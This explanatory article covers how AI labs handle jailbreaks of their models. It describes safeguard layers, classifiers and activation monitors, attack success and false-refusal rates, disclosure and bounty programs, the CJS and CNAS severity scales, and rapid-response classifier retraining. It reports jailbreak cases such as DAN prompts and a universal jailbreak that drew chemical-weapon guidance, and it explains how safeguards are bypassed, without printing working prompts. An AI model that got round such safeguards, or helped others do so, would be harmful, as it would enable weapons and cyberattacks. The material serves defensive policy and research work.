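# How AI labs patch safety behavior after jailbreaks are discovered

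## What is a jailbreak, and what can a lab change after release?

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They also run filters around the models and restrict who may use them and for what. These measures are a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block. When someone finds a jailbreak after release, the lab can change part of the system to stop it, and any such change is a patch.

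Fortune (2023) traced the word "jailbreak" to the ways people get around the restrictions on devices like the iPhone to add their own apps. The best-known early chatbot jailbreaks were the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which circulated in ChatGPT's first months. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) recounted how a 22-year-old college student used one to get ChatGPT to offer opinions on Hitler, a subject it would normally decline.

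The same added DAN text worked on questions about hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and prohibited sexual content, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS. This makes DAN a universal jailbreak, meaning that it works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a few. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets through only requests that are probably harmless but that the company's filters deliberately block.

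OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its July model, gives a practical reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks. Meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each exchange, the model's work gets worse and the attack takes much more effort.

What counts as a "universal" jailbreak is partly a matter of convention. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demo that challenged participants to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Four participants got through all eight. Anthropic counted one of their jailbreaks as universal and another as borderline, because it needed substantial reworking for some questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (authorized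 attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses) in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. That result doesn't rule out narrow jailbreaks, and CNAS notes that the testers found some.

People also disagree about what a jailbreak has to get past. In June 2026 a jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator published screenshots as evidence of having broken Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that coaxing the model past its conversational refusals was a well-known limitation, and that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help toward something like a bioweapon. OpenAI uses the word more loosely in its system cards, where the basic jailbreak tests attack the model alone, with the production filters off. Both usages seem reasonable, but they produce very different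 numbers, and a jailbreak in the looser sense may not need a patch if the filters still catch the output.

### The parts of a deployed system

After release, a lab can change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Refusal training adjusts these weights. The lab can also change the system around the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the lab places ahead of the user's text, and classifiers are smaller automated systems that flag or block harmful use. The lab also sets rules about accounts and access.

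Suppose a chemist asks Fable 5 for help redesigning a drug molecule. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the early steps. Classifiers run on every request and check everything the model will read, including files, web search results and the app's memory, so text the chemist never typed can trigger a block. Drug design is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve medicine or a weapon, and the biology classifier will often flag it. The app then re-runs the request on a fallback model, the less capable Opus 5, and displays a notice. The conversation stays on Opus until the chemist switches back. Developers who reach Fable 5 through the API, the interface other software uses to call the model, get no automatic switch unless they have set one up. Their program receives a response with the normal success code and a stop reason.

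If the request passes, the model may still refuse it. If the model starts to answer, more checks run as it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest account of these checks. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI uses activation classifiers, which monitor the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each word. When these numbers suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. In all conversations, a fast classifier looks for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics and passes what it finds to a slower model, a "safety reasoner", which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

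An account that crosses OpenAI's risk thresholds may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI can then apply stricter blocking to the account, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. It also trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary that it can switch on for riskier accounts.

Labs can also use access rules to loosen safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use a software flaw) under ordinary safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners as Mythos 5.

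### What a lab can change

A lab can patch any of these parts. Labs rarely publish how long a change took, so the speeds below are rough estimates, based on dated cases where they exist.

| Part | What a change involves | Rough speed | What it can break | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Retraining on new examples of what to refuse, then retesting | Weeks to months, often with the next model | Answers to harmless requests; other safety behavior | Usually, through a new model name or version |
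| System prompt | Editing the instruction text | Hours to days | Behavior in unrelated conversations | Sometimes; Anthropic publishes its prompts |
| Classifiers | Retraining, or moving the point at which they block | Weeks to retrain; probably far less to move the blocking point | Harmless requests that resemble the attack | Only by its effects, unless the lab announces it |
| Fallback | Changing which model receives flagged requests | Probably days | Quality of the answers | Yes, where the app shows a notice |
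| Account enforcement | Restricting or banning accounts, or changing the thresholds for review | Same day for a single account | Legitimate security or biology work | Mostly just to the account's owner |
| Access rules | Verifying identity, limiting a model to vetted users, or withdrawing it | Hours to withdraw; weeks for a vetting program | Everyone's ordinary use, if the lab withdraws the model | Yes |

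The classifier estimate is based on two cases from Fable 5. Anthropic suspended the model on June 12, after a US government order that followed a reported bypass, and had a retrained cybersecurity classifier ready by June 30. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's rewrite of the biology classifier, which took several weeks. The suspension took effect immediately and applied to every user, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

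Labs tend to save changes to the weights for a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9 and put its newer robustness training into Astra, which followed on September 3. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the July family. But retraining usually changes more than one result. On OpenAI's biology tests, Sol wrongly refused about 1% of harmless requests, down from 8% for GPT-5.5, while its rate of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. Astra raised the rate of safe responses to 99.8%, but wrong refusals rose again to about 2%. OpenAI trains these refusals separately from the classifiers so that a weakness in one layer is less likely to appear in the other.

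System prompts are the easiest part to edit. For example, when GPT-5.6 operates a computer, the system message contains the rules on when it must ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI lists being able to update these rules quickly as one benefit of this approach.

### How labs measure a safeguard

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that get prohibited output. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts for its 2025 tests, and the rate was 86% on a version of Claude without classifiers and 4.4% on a version with them.

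A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 4.4% per attempt, the chance over fifty attempts is about 89%. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent (many fail for the same reason, and attackers learn as they go). The effect of repeated attempts explains why OpenAI also reports a worst-case figure, in which the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts.

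What a tester counts as success also matters. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI counted how many tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, an attacker could complete with every safeguard running. Using the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, an attacker could complete 10.0% of them at first and 0% after OpenAI added mitigations, though the 0% applies only to that jailbreak.

Two further rates measure how well a safeguard separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested Astra for OpenAI, found a true positive rate of 82.9% and a false positive rate of 4.7%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were about 66% and 1%. Neither system is simply better on this test, since Astra caught more harmful requests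 but also blocked more harmless ones. In practice, harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If 100 out of 100,000 biology questions were harmful, safeguards with Astra's rates would stop about 83 of the harmful questions and nearly 4,700 of the harmless ones.

Labs deliberately accept some of these false positives. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous requests are from 0 to 100, and nearly everything truly harmful scores above 80. If the lab blocks requests that score 60 or higher, those between 60 and 80 are the margin. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any of its earlier models. Because of this margin, a minor jailbreak can succeed and still yield nothing dangerous.

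### Snapshots and aliases

Developers who build on a model need to know that its behavior will stay the same, so labs offer snapshots, which are model versions that are supposed to stay fixed. According to OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra*, locking in a snapshot keeps performance and behavior consistent. An alias is a name that the provider can point at newer versions. On October 7, 2026, for example, OpenAI updated its `chat-latest` alias, which follows whatever model paying ChatGPT users get.

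A model's name does not always show whether it is a pinned snapshot or an alias. Anthropic used to put a date in each snapshot's name, and a shorter name without the date was an alias. From the 4.6 generation of Claude onward, the names have no date but each is still a pinned snapshot, which Anthropic says developers commonly misunderstand. Snapshots also expire. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that in June 2026 the company told developers it would remove several older image models from the API on December 1.

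A snapshot fixes a model's weights, but a lab can still replace the classifiers around the model. Anthropic promises in *The next generation of Claude Models* that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change, and replacing the classifiers does not break that promise. Anthropic replaced them twice for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, first for cybersecurity and then for biology, without changing the model's name. The biology update reached Anthropic's own apps and API on August 6, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a while, the same question to Fable 5 could be answered on one service and blocked on another.

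Labs may make smaller changes without publishing a date. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in launch week, he or she was switched to a weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. One question from one user is weak evidence, and the article does not establish what changed. But Anthropic says its classifiers might change over time in response to feedback, and someone who had recorded only the model's name could not explain the difference.

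### Why a jailbreak differs from a software bug

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software bug by finding the faulty line and rewriting it, which removes the flaw for every input that ran through that line. Anthropic acknowledges that no software is immune to vulnerabilities, but says they are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

The difference comes from how developers train safeguards. They give the model or classifier many examples of what to allow and what to refuse instead of writing a rule for each possible request. Training then fits a boundary between allowed and refused requests. As CNAS explains, that boundary is an approximation. Better examples make it more accurate, but no model generalizes perfectly to inputs unlike its training examples. A jailbreak is a harmful request that falls on the permitted side. There is rarely one faulty line of code to correct,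 so the lab trains on more examples that resemble the attack. This moves the boundary, including in places where the lab didn't want it to move. For example, the new classifier in Anthropic's June patch for Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did.

Some of the surrounding parts do behave like ordinary software. If a routing rule sends flagged requests to the wrong model, or an access list includes the wrong accounts, an engineer can correct it. Labs have also borrowed the regression test from software, re-running old failures to check that they have not come back. Before Astra's release, OpenAI re-ran historical jailbreaks and found no material regressions, but it also searched for new techniques and found additional jailbreaks that it then had to mitigate. OpenAI thinks some universal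 jailbreaks will likely exist for any model built on deep learning, and Anthropic calls full robustness probably impossible. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks with no near-term mitigation, where the attack exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

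## How do reports reach a lab, and how is severity judged?

Before a lab can patch a jailbreak, it has to learn that the jailbreak exists and decide how much it matters. Labs look for attacks themselves and also rely on reports from outsiders. Anthropic's report on its safeguards for ASL-3, a standard of protection for its more capable models, lists threat intelligence, rapid response, and a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The ways an outsider can report a jailbreak depend on which company made the model and what the jailbreak produces.

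A researcher who finds a technique that gets Claude Fable 5 to help with a cyberattack can report it to Anthropic through an open program without signing anything. If the same technique also gets the model to help with a biological weapon, the researcher has to apply to a separate program and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). If it works on Google's Gemini too, the official ways to report it are a feedback button and a legal complaint form.

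### Where a finding can go

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of these routes. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several labs before release. Both draw partly on their own experience reporting jailbreaks.

| Channel | Who can use it | What the finder may publish | What the finder gets back |
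|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) jailbreaks | Researchers the lab accepts | Nothing without the lab's consent | A grade from the lab, possibly money |
| Anthropic's HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | The finding, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | A review, but no money |
| Email | Anyone | Often unclear | Sometimes only an automatic reply |
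| Feedback inside the product | Any user | No special terms | At Google, no acknowledgement of a thumbs-down |
| Government testing | Official institutes working with the lab | Sometimes a summary, in the lab's own safety documents | Direct contact with the lab |
| Public posting | Anyone | Everything | Attention, and sometimes a public denial |

The bounties started as small, closed programs. Anthropic first invited selected researchers to attack its released models through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms. It then offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against a safeguard system it had not yet deployed. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a similar round for an updated version of its classifiers, also before deployment. These two rounds were more like pre-release tests than a way to report flaws in something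 people already use.

The secrecy terms are broad. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's program forbids participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without express consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, completion, finding and communication. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, it's unclear whether the finder may warn the competitor.

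Anthropic's newer program, which covers only cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, has very different terms. Researchers don't sign an NDA, they can publish once they have coordinated the timing, and they can report the same jailbreak to any other company it affects.

Anthropic's rules were less welcoming shortly before that. Its May 2026 policy for its general bug bounty put jailbreaks out of scope and gave a separate email address for reporting them. Anthropic promised to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days and not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it isn't clear that either promise covered jailbreaks sent to that address. Legal protection matters because testing for harmful output can itself violate a lab's usage policy. An address without clear legal protection is not much of a safe channel, but its existence means Barton-Cooper and Gleave go slightly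 too far when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to safely report a CBRN jailbreak.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content from any vulnerability disclosure programs they have. Those programs cover conventional security flaws, such as ways to steal company data, get into other users' accounts or bypass a login. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's two alternatives. One is to give a response a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but the user gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, and Google says it may take no action on what is submitted. Both are designed for reporting a particular response, and neither has a proper place to describe the method that produced it.

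SpaceXAI directs people to an email address for reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests by Gleave's FAR.AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 were each jailbroken for under $300. These results make the exclusions look worse, because Google and SpaceXAI are the companies that keep jailbreaks out of their disclosure programs. Outsiders therefore seem to have the worst reporting options for the models that are cheapest to jailbreak. Four models are far too few to show that better reporting makes a model safer, and a company that spends heavily on safeguards may simply be more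 likely to have both better reporting and safer models.

Government testers get much closer access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with labs to test models before release. CNAS reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. For Fable 5, it developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, it extended that jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

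Even testers with access and a good reputation don't control the fix. Gleave's FAR.AI has contacts at many labs, but the article describes its experience as uneven. Labs listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide on their own when to release updates, and don't guarantee any action.

Some people who find jailbreaks post them publicly instead of reporting them to the lab, as Pliny the Liberator did with Fable 5. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that jailbreak claims have no established process comparable to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. When the finder and the lab disagree, readers mostly have to decide whom to trust.

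A lab may also mark a reported jailbreak "resolved" when it still works. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item that cites IEEE Spectrum, describes a researcher who worked with staff from CERT, the vulnerability-response group at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The researcher found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked those two "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher retried one and found that the identical prompts still worked. The researcher also says that Anthropic did not answer further reports. This is one person's account, told secondhand, so it may be inaccurate, and it can't show how often this happens.

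### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in the summer of 2026, after a report from Amazon researchers led to a dispute with the US government over how serious a Fable 5 bypass was. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. The scale is meant to give developers and governments consistent terms for the risk from a particular jailbreak. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes.

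| Axis | What reviewers judge | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Results that existing tools or weaker models can match |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A technique that carries over to many of them | A technique that works on only one vulnerability |
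| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the known technique to a working attack | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential |

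Reviewers first score capability gain from 0 to 4, considering the quality of the output as well as its subject. If the jailbroken model produces twenty supposed exploits and only an expert could tell which two work, the score is lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. If the score is 0, reviewers classify the finding as CJS-0 without scoring the other axes.

This stopping rule keeps a harmless jailbreak from scoring higher because it is popular. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the published examples. A jailbreak that yields only a tutorial-level SQL injection, an old and well-documented attack on databases, is rated CJS-0. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

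If the jailbreak does give attackers something new, reviewers score the other three axes and add up all four numbers. The total puts the finding in one of five bands:

- CJS-0, None or "Informational"
- CJS-1, Low
- CJS-2, Medium
- CJS-3, High
- CJS-4, Critical

Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below it, so a CJS-4 jailbreak should be much more than twice as bad as a CJS-2.

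Two of the axes look similar but concern different kinds of skill. Capability gain is about expertise in cybersecurity, and ease of weaponization is about expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes a very skilled prompter days to reproduce, but then produces work that impresses a professional hacker, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

Reviewers can raise the computed severity level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it when several open jailbreaks are worse in combination, or when a single output is alarming by itself. For example, a technique that finds only one vulnerability gets 0 for breadth, but reviewers can raise its level if that vulnerability is new, critical and present in software that half the internet runs. The rule also stops a lab from downgrading its own flaw after the scores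 are added up. A lab can still choose low scores in the first place, and choosing the scores involves most of the judgment.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in the widely used logging software Log4j, to show how much a jailbreak's severity depends on what attackers can already do. If a jailbroken AI model had found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, the capability gain would have been large, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could have found it. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw in the same way today, the capability gain would be 0 and the finding would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

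The floor rule only limits what reviewers can do within one assessment. A later assessment can still come out lower because the tools available to everyone have improved, so a CJS level means little without a date.

I think measuring danger against existing tools is basically right, since a jailbreak that only does what a free scanner can do doesn't help an attacker much. But it can be hard to say what counts as an existing tool. If a competitor's model can do the same task after someone spends $300 breaking it, counting that capability as already widely available would let one company's weak safeguards lower the severity of another company's jailbreaks. Anthropic also had an interest in this baseline. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts Anthropic's finding that several less capable models could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had shown. That finding would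 probably put the Amazon report at or near the bottom of the scale.

The severity score also depends on discoverability, so publishing a jailbreak raises its score and keeping it confidential under an NDA lowers it. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it also means a lab can lower a flaw's score by keeping the finder quiet instead of fixing the flaw.

Anthropic's safety documents have since used severity language. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the same there as on the CJS scale, the statement does not rule out jailbreaks rated High.

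### CNAS's axes and other scales

CNAS proposed its own four axes for judging severity on June 26, 2026, a few days before Anthropic's draft. Universality is the range of requests a jailbreak works on, from a single prompt to many prompts in several domains. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for only one exchange, through a longer conversation, or through an extended task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how much more dangerous the resulting content is than what people can already get. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, and CNAS treats publishing the exact prompt as worse than publishing the general technique.

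CNAS's axes largely overlap with Anthropic's scale. "Unlocks" roughly corresponds to capability gain, "universality" to breadth, and "diffusion" to a mix of discoverability and ease of weaponization. Universality covers more than breadth because Anthropic counts only offensive cyber tasks. A jailbreak that also helped with a chemical weapon would therefore score higher on universality but not on breadth.

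The main addition is depth, which measures whether a jailbreak keeps working over a long task. The UK institute's Fable 5 jailbreak moved from the bottom of this axis to the top when the institute extended it from single exchanges to agent work. Anthropic has no separate axis for that change, though it could affect the scores for capability gain or breadth. Depth seems important enough to record separately because serious cyberattacks take many exchanges with a model.

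The two proposals also differ in who judges severity. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to receive new reports, reproduce the attack and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. They would then assess the risk and authorize public disclosure. CNAS wants the government's response to match that assessment. Responses involving the model could range from patching the one jailbreak, to broader safeguard corrections and identity checks, to cutting off public access. Officials could also strengthen likely targets, for example by helping organizations secure systems threatened by the capability the jailbreak unlocks.

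Neither set of axes accounts for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber says a jailbreak that is only embarrassing in a customer service chatbot could be disastrous in a model that can act on its own inside a company's production systems. The newsletter bases this criticism on the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a 0 to 10 rating for software flaws that Anthropic cites as a model. CVSS became the main basis for deciding what to fix first, even though a base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that prioritizing by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency has replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that uses more context.

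This is a good argument against acting on a CJS level alone, but a weaker one against having the scale, because a lab with millions of customers can't assess each one's systems. The lab can rate the jailbreak and leave customers to work out their own exposure, although Resilient Cyber admits that most organizations never did that extra work with CVSS.

0DIN, an outside bounty program that accepts jailbreak reports, has its own 0-to-10 severity scale. According to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score rises with the number of models and vendors affected, the range of subjects and the danger of the output. OWASP, a software security organization, is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. A founding member of that project, who writes the newsletter Resilient Cyber, thinks OWASP would be the most natural home for a jailbreak standard because companies shouldn't control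 the scale that rates their own products.

In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported a CVSS-style proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's, so the labs may be converging on common terms, though that won't settle who assigns the scores.

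### Should finders stay quiet?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that labs judge the severity of their own flaws and then control what the finder can say about them. Labs like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason not to admit to a universal jailbreak. In the bounty programs, the lab also grades submissions against a rubric that researchers can't see. A finding that one company treats as top severity may get a low rating at another. Researchers who disagree have no independent body to appeal to, and those who have signed an NDA can't argue their case publicly.

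The article also suggests that labs might ignore reports out of fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. As evidence that labs worry about liability, it cites OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of a bill limiting liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though the company later walked back its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any lab left a report unanswered for this reason. Reports could also go unanswered because a lab has too few staff to handle them.

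There is a strong case for keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed, because anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it immediately, and people are looking for them. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking actor who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. They accept that finders shouldn't post a powerful jailbreak before the lab has patched it. The disagreement is about how long the secrecy should last and how much it should cover.

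Labs could justify keeping jailbreak details confidential for longer than software companies need to with their bugs. A patch for a jailbreak moves an approximate boundary, so a small variation on a "resolved" attack may still work, and the original may work on a competitor's model. Publishing the exact prompt would therefore give attackers a good starting point even after the fix. The Claude jailbreak reportedly kept working after Anthropic marked the report "resolved". If that account is right, publishing the prompts at that point would have given people a working attack. But the problem came to light only because the researcher tested again and was free to talk about it.

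Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise that seems better than either extreme. NDAs would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work at a high level once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. The public could then learn that a universal jailbreak existed and how long it lasted, without learning how to repeat it. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected labs immediately.

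Anthropic already accepts something like this for cyber jailbreaks, but not for biological ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic needed to show a credible process after the government's intervention over Fable 5. That may well be part of it. Another possible reason is that defenders can repair software after a jailbroken model reveals a vulnerability, but nobody can patch human biology in the same way. A leaked bioweapon jailbreak could therefore do damage that no later fix would undo. This justifies keeping biological details secret for longer, but not an indefinite ban on mentioning that a flaw existed.

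Google objects to the whole idea of a disclosure program for jailbreaks. It argues that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and prefers to collect reports inside its products. Jailbreaks do differ technically from ordinary bugs in this way, and feedback buttons probably help with widespread problems such as offensive answers. But a slow fix is not a reason to refuse a detailed report, because a lab that receives one can restrict access or watch for the technique while it works on something better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes require long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

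Closed channels also risk driving researchers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some researchers now publish on X instead of signing NDAs, and that commenters on Hacker News criticized the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious person who found a jailbreak might sell it on the black market. By that reasoning, its open cyber program has a gap because it pays nothing.

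### Proposed remedies

Each lab could make some changes on its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want labs to accept reports all year across many kinds of harm, instead of running bounties for a month or two on one narrow target. They also want labs to publish their severity rubrics in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. To overrule the expert, a lab would need approval from its leadership and have to count the case in its published statistics.

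Their larger proposal is a clearinghouse, an independent organization between finders and labs. It would check who the submitters are, grade each jailbreak against a common rubric, and tell all affected labs and relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give the labs a reasonable period to fix the problem. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the labs, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long the fixes took.

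Software security already has an organization like this, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which is also part of the Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988, it has taken in vulnerability reports, coordinated fixes between vendors and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Labs don't have to cooperate. The researcher whose "resolved" jailbreak reportedly still worked had collaborated with CERT staff, so working with a respected partner may not get a lab's attention.

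An embargo is also harder to design for jailbreaks than for software. A software vendor usually has a patch ready when the embargo ends, but a jailbreak may still have no good fix, and publishing its details on schedule would then release a working attack. A fixed deadline makes more sense for announcing that the jailbreak exists than for releasing the method. The clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working attacks, making it an attractive target for theft.

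Labs can share findings directly with each other, which could protect several companies' users from one jailbreak without making it public. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, and its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that actionable information needs to reach the right people in time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on how much the members use the arrangement. CNAS suggests monthly meetings between model providers, CAISI and the NSA to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

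No major lab appears to publish regular figures on how many jailbreak reports it receives or how long it takes to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the speed of labs' responses as opaque to policymakers and the public. Outsiders can learn that testers broke GPT-5.5 in six hours, but not how long it typically takes to get from a report to a working patch. Labs would also have to agree on when a jailbreak counts as fixed. If marking a report "resolved" were enough, the Claude jailbreak that reportedly still worked would have counted. A better measure would require someone to rerun the original attack and some close variants and find that they fail.

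## How is a classifier updated to block a new attack?

Once a lab has reproduced a reported jailbreak, it needs to update the classifier to catch variations that nobody has sent yet, because an attacker can get past a block on the exact prompt by rewording it. Researchers have found that a lab can prepare for these variations by having a language model write many similar attacks and retraining the classifier on them.

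Retraining a classifier is usually the fastest technical repair because the main model stays as it is. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang et al., 2025) points out that retraining a frontier model takes so much time and money that its safety training can lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. A developer can retrain a small, separate classifier far more often.

### Rapid response

In November 2024, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues) proposed this kind of repair. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and New York University, noted that people had publicly broken even strong jailbreak defenses within hours of release, and that a decade of similar research on image recognition had made little progress. So they measured how well a developer could fix a vulnerability after seeing someone exploit it, rather than trying to build a safeguard that would stop every attack.

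The method assumes that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, from the harmful answer, even if it couldn't do so in time to stop it. This is fairly realistic, since a slow automated check or a human reviewer can read a conversation after the user has left. It also means that the first few attacks succeed. The developer then works through four steps:

1. Collect one or more examples of the successful attack.
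2. Have a language model summarize the attack's strategy and write new attacks that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests. The researchers call this "jailbreak proliferation" and made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. Build a filter from the examples, the generated variants and a set of harmless prompts.
4. Test the filter on new attacks that use the same strategy, on altered versions of the strategy, and on harmless prompts.

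Peng and colleagues tried this with six published attack strategies on three models: GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. Each model sat behind Llama Guard 2, a "guard model" from Meta that screens prompts and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The harmful requests in the training attacks differed from those in the test attacks, so a filter couldn't do well by memorizing the subjects. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers compared five ways of building the filter.

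| Defense | How it works | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | A language model writes text patterns, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one | Very good on familiar attacks, much worse on altered ones |
| Embedding similarity | The system turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple classifier separates attacks from harmless prompts | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
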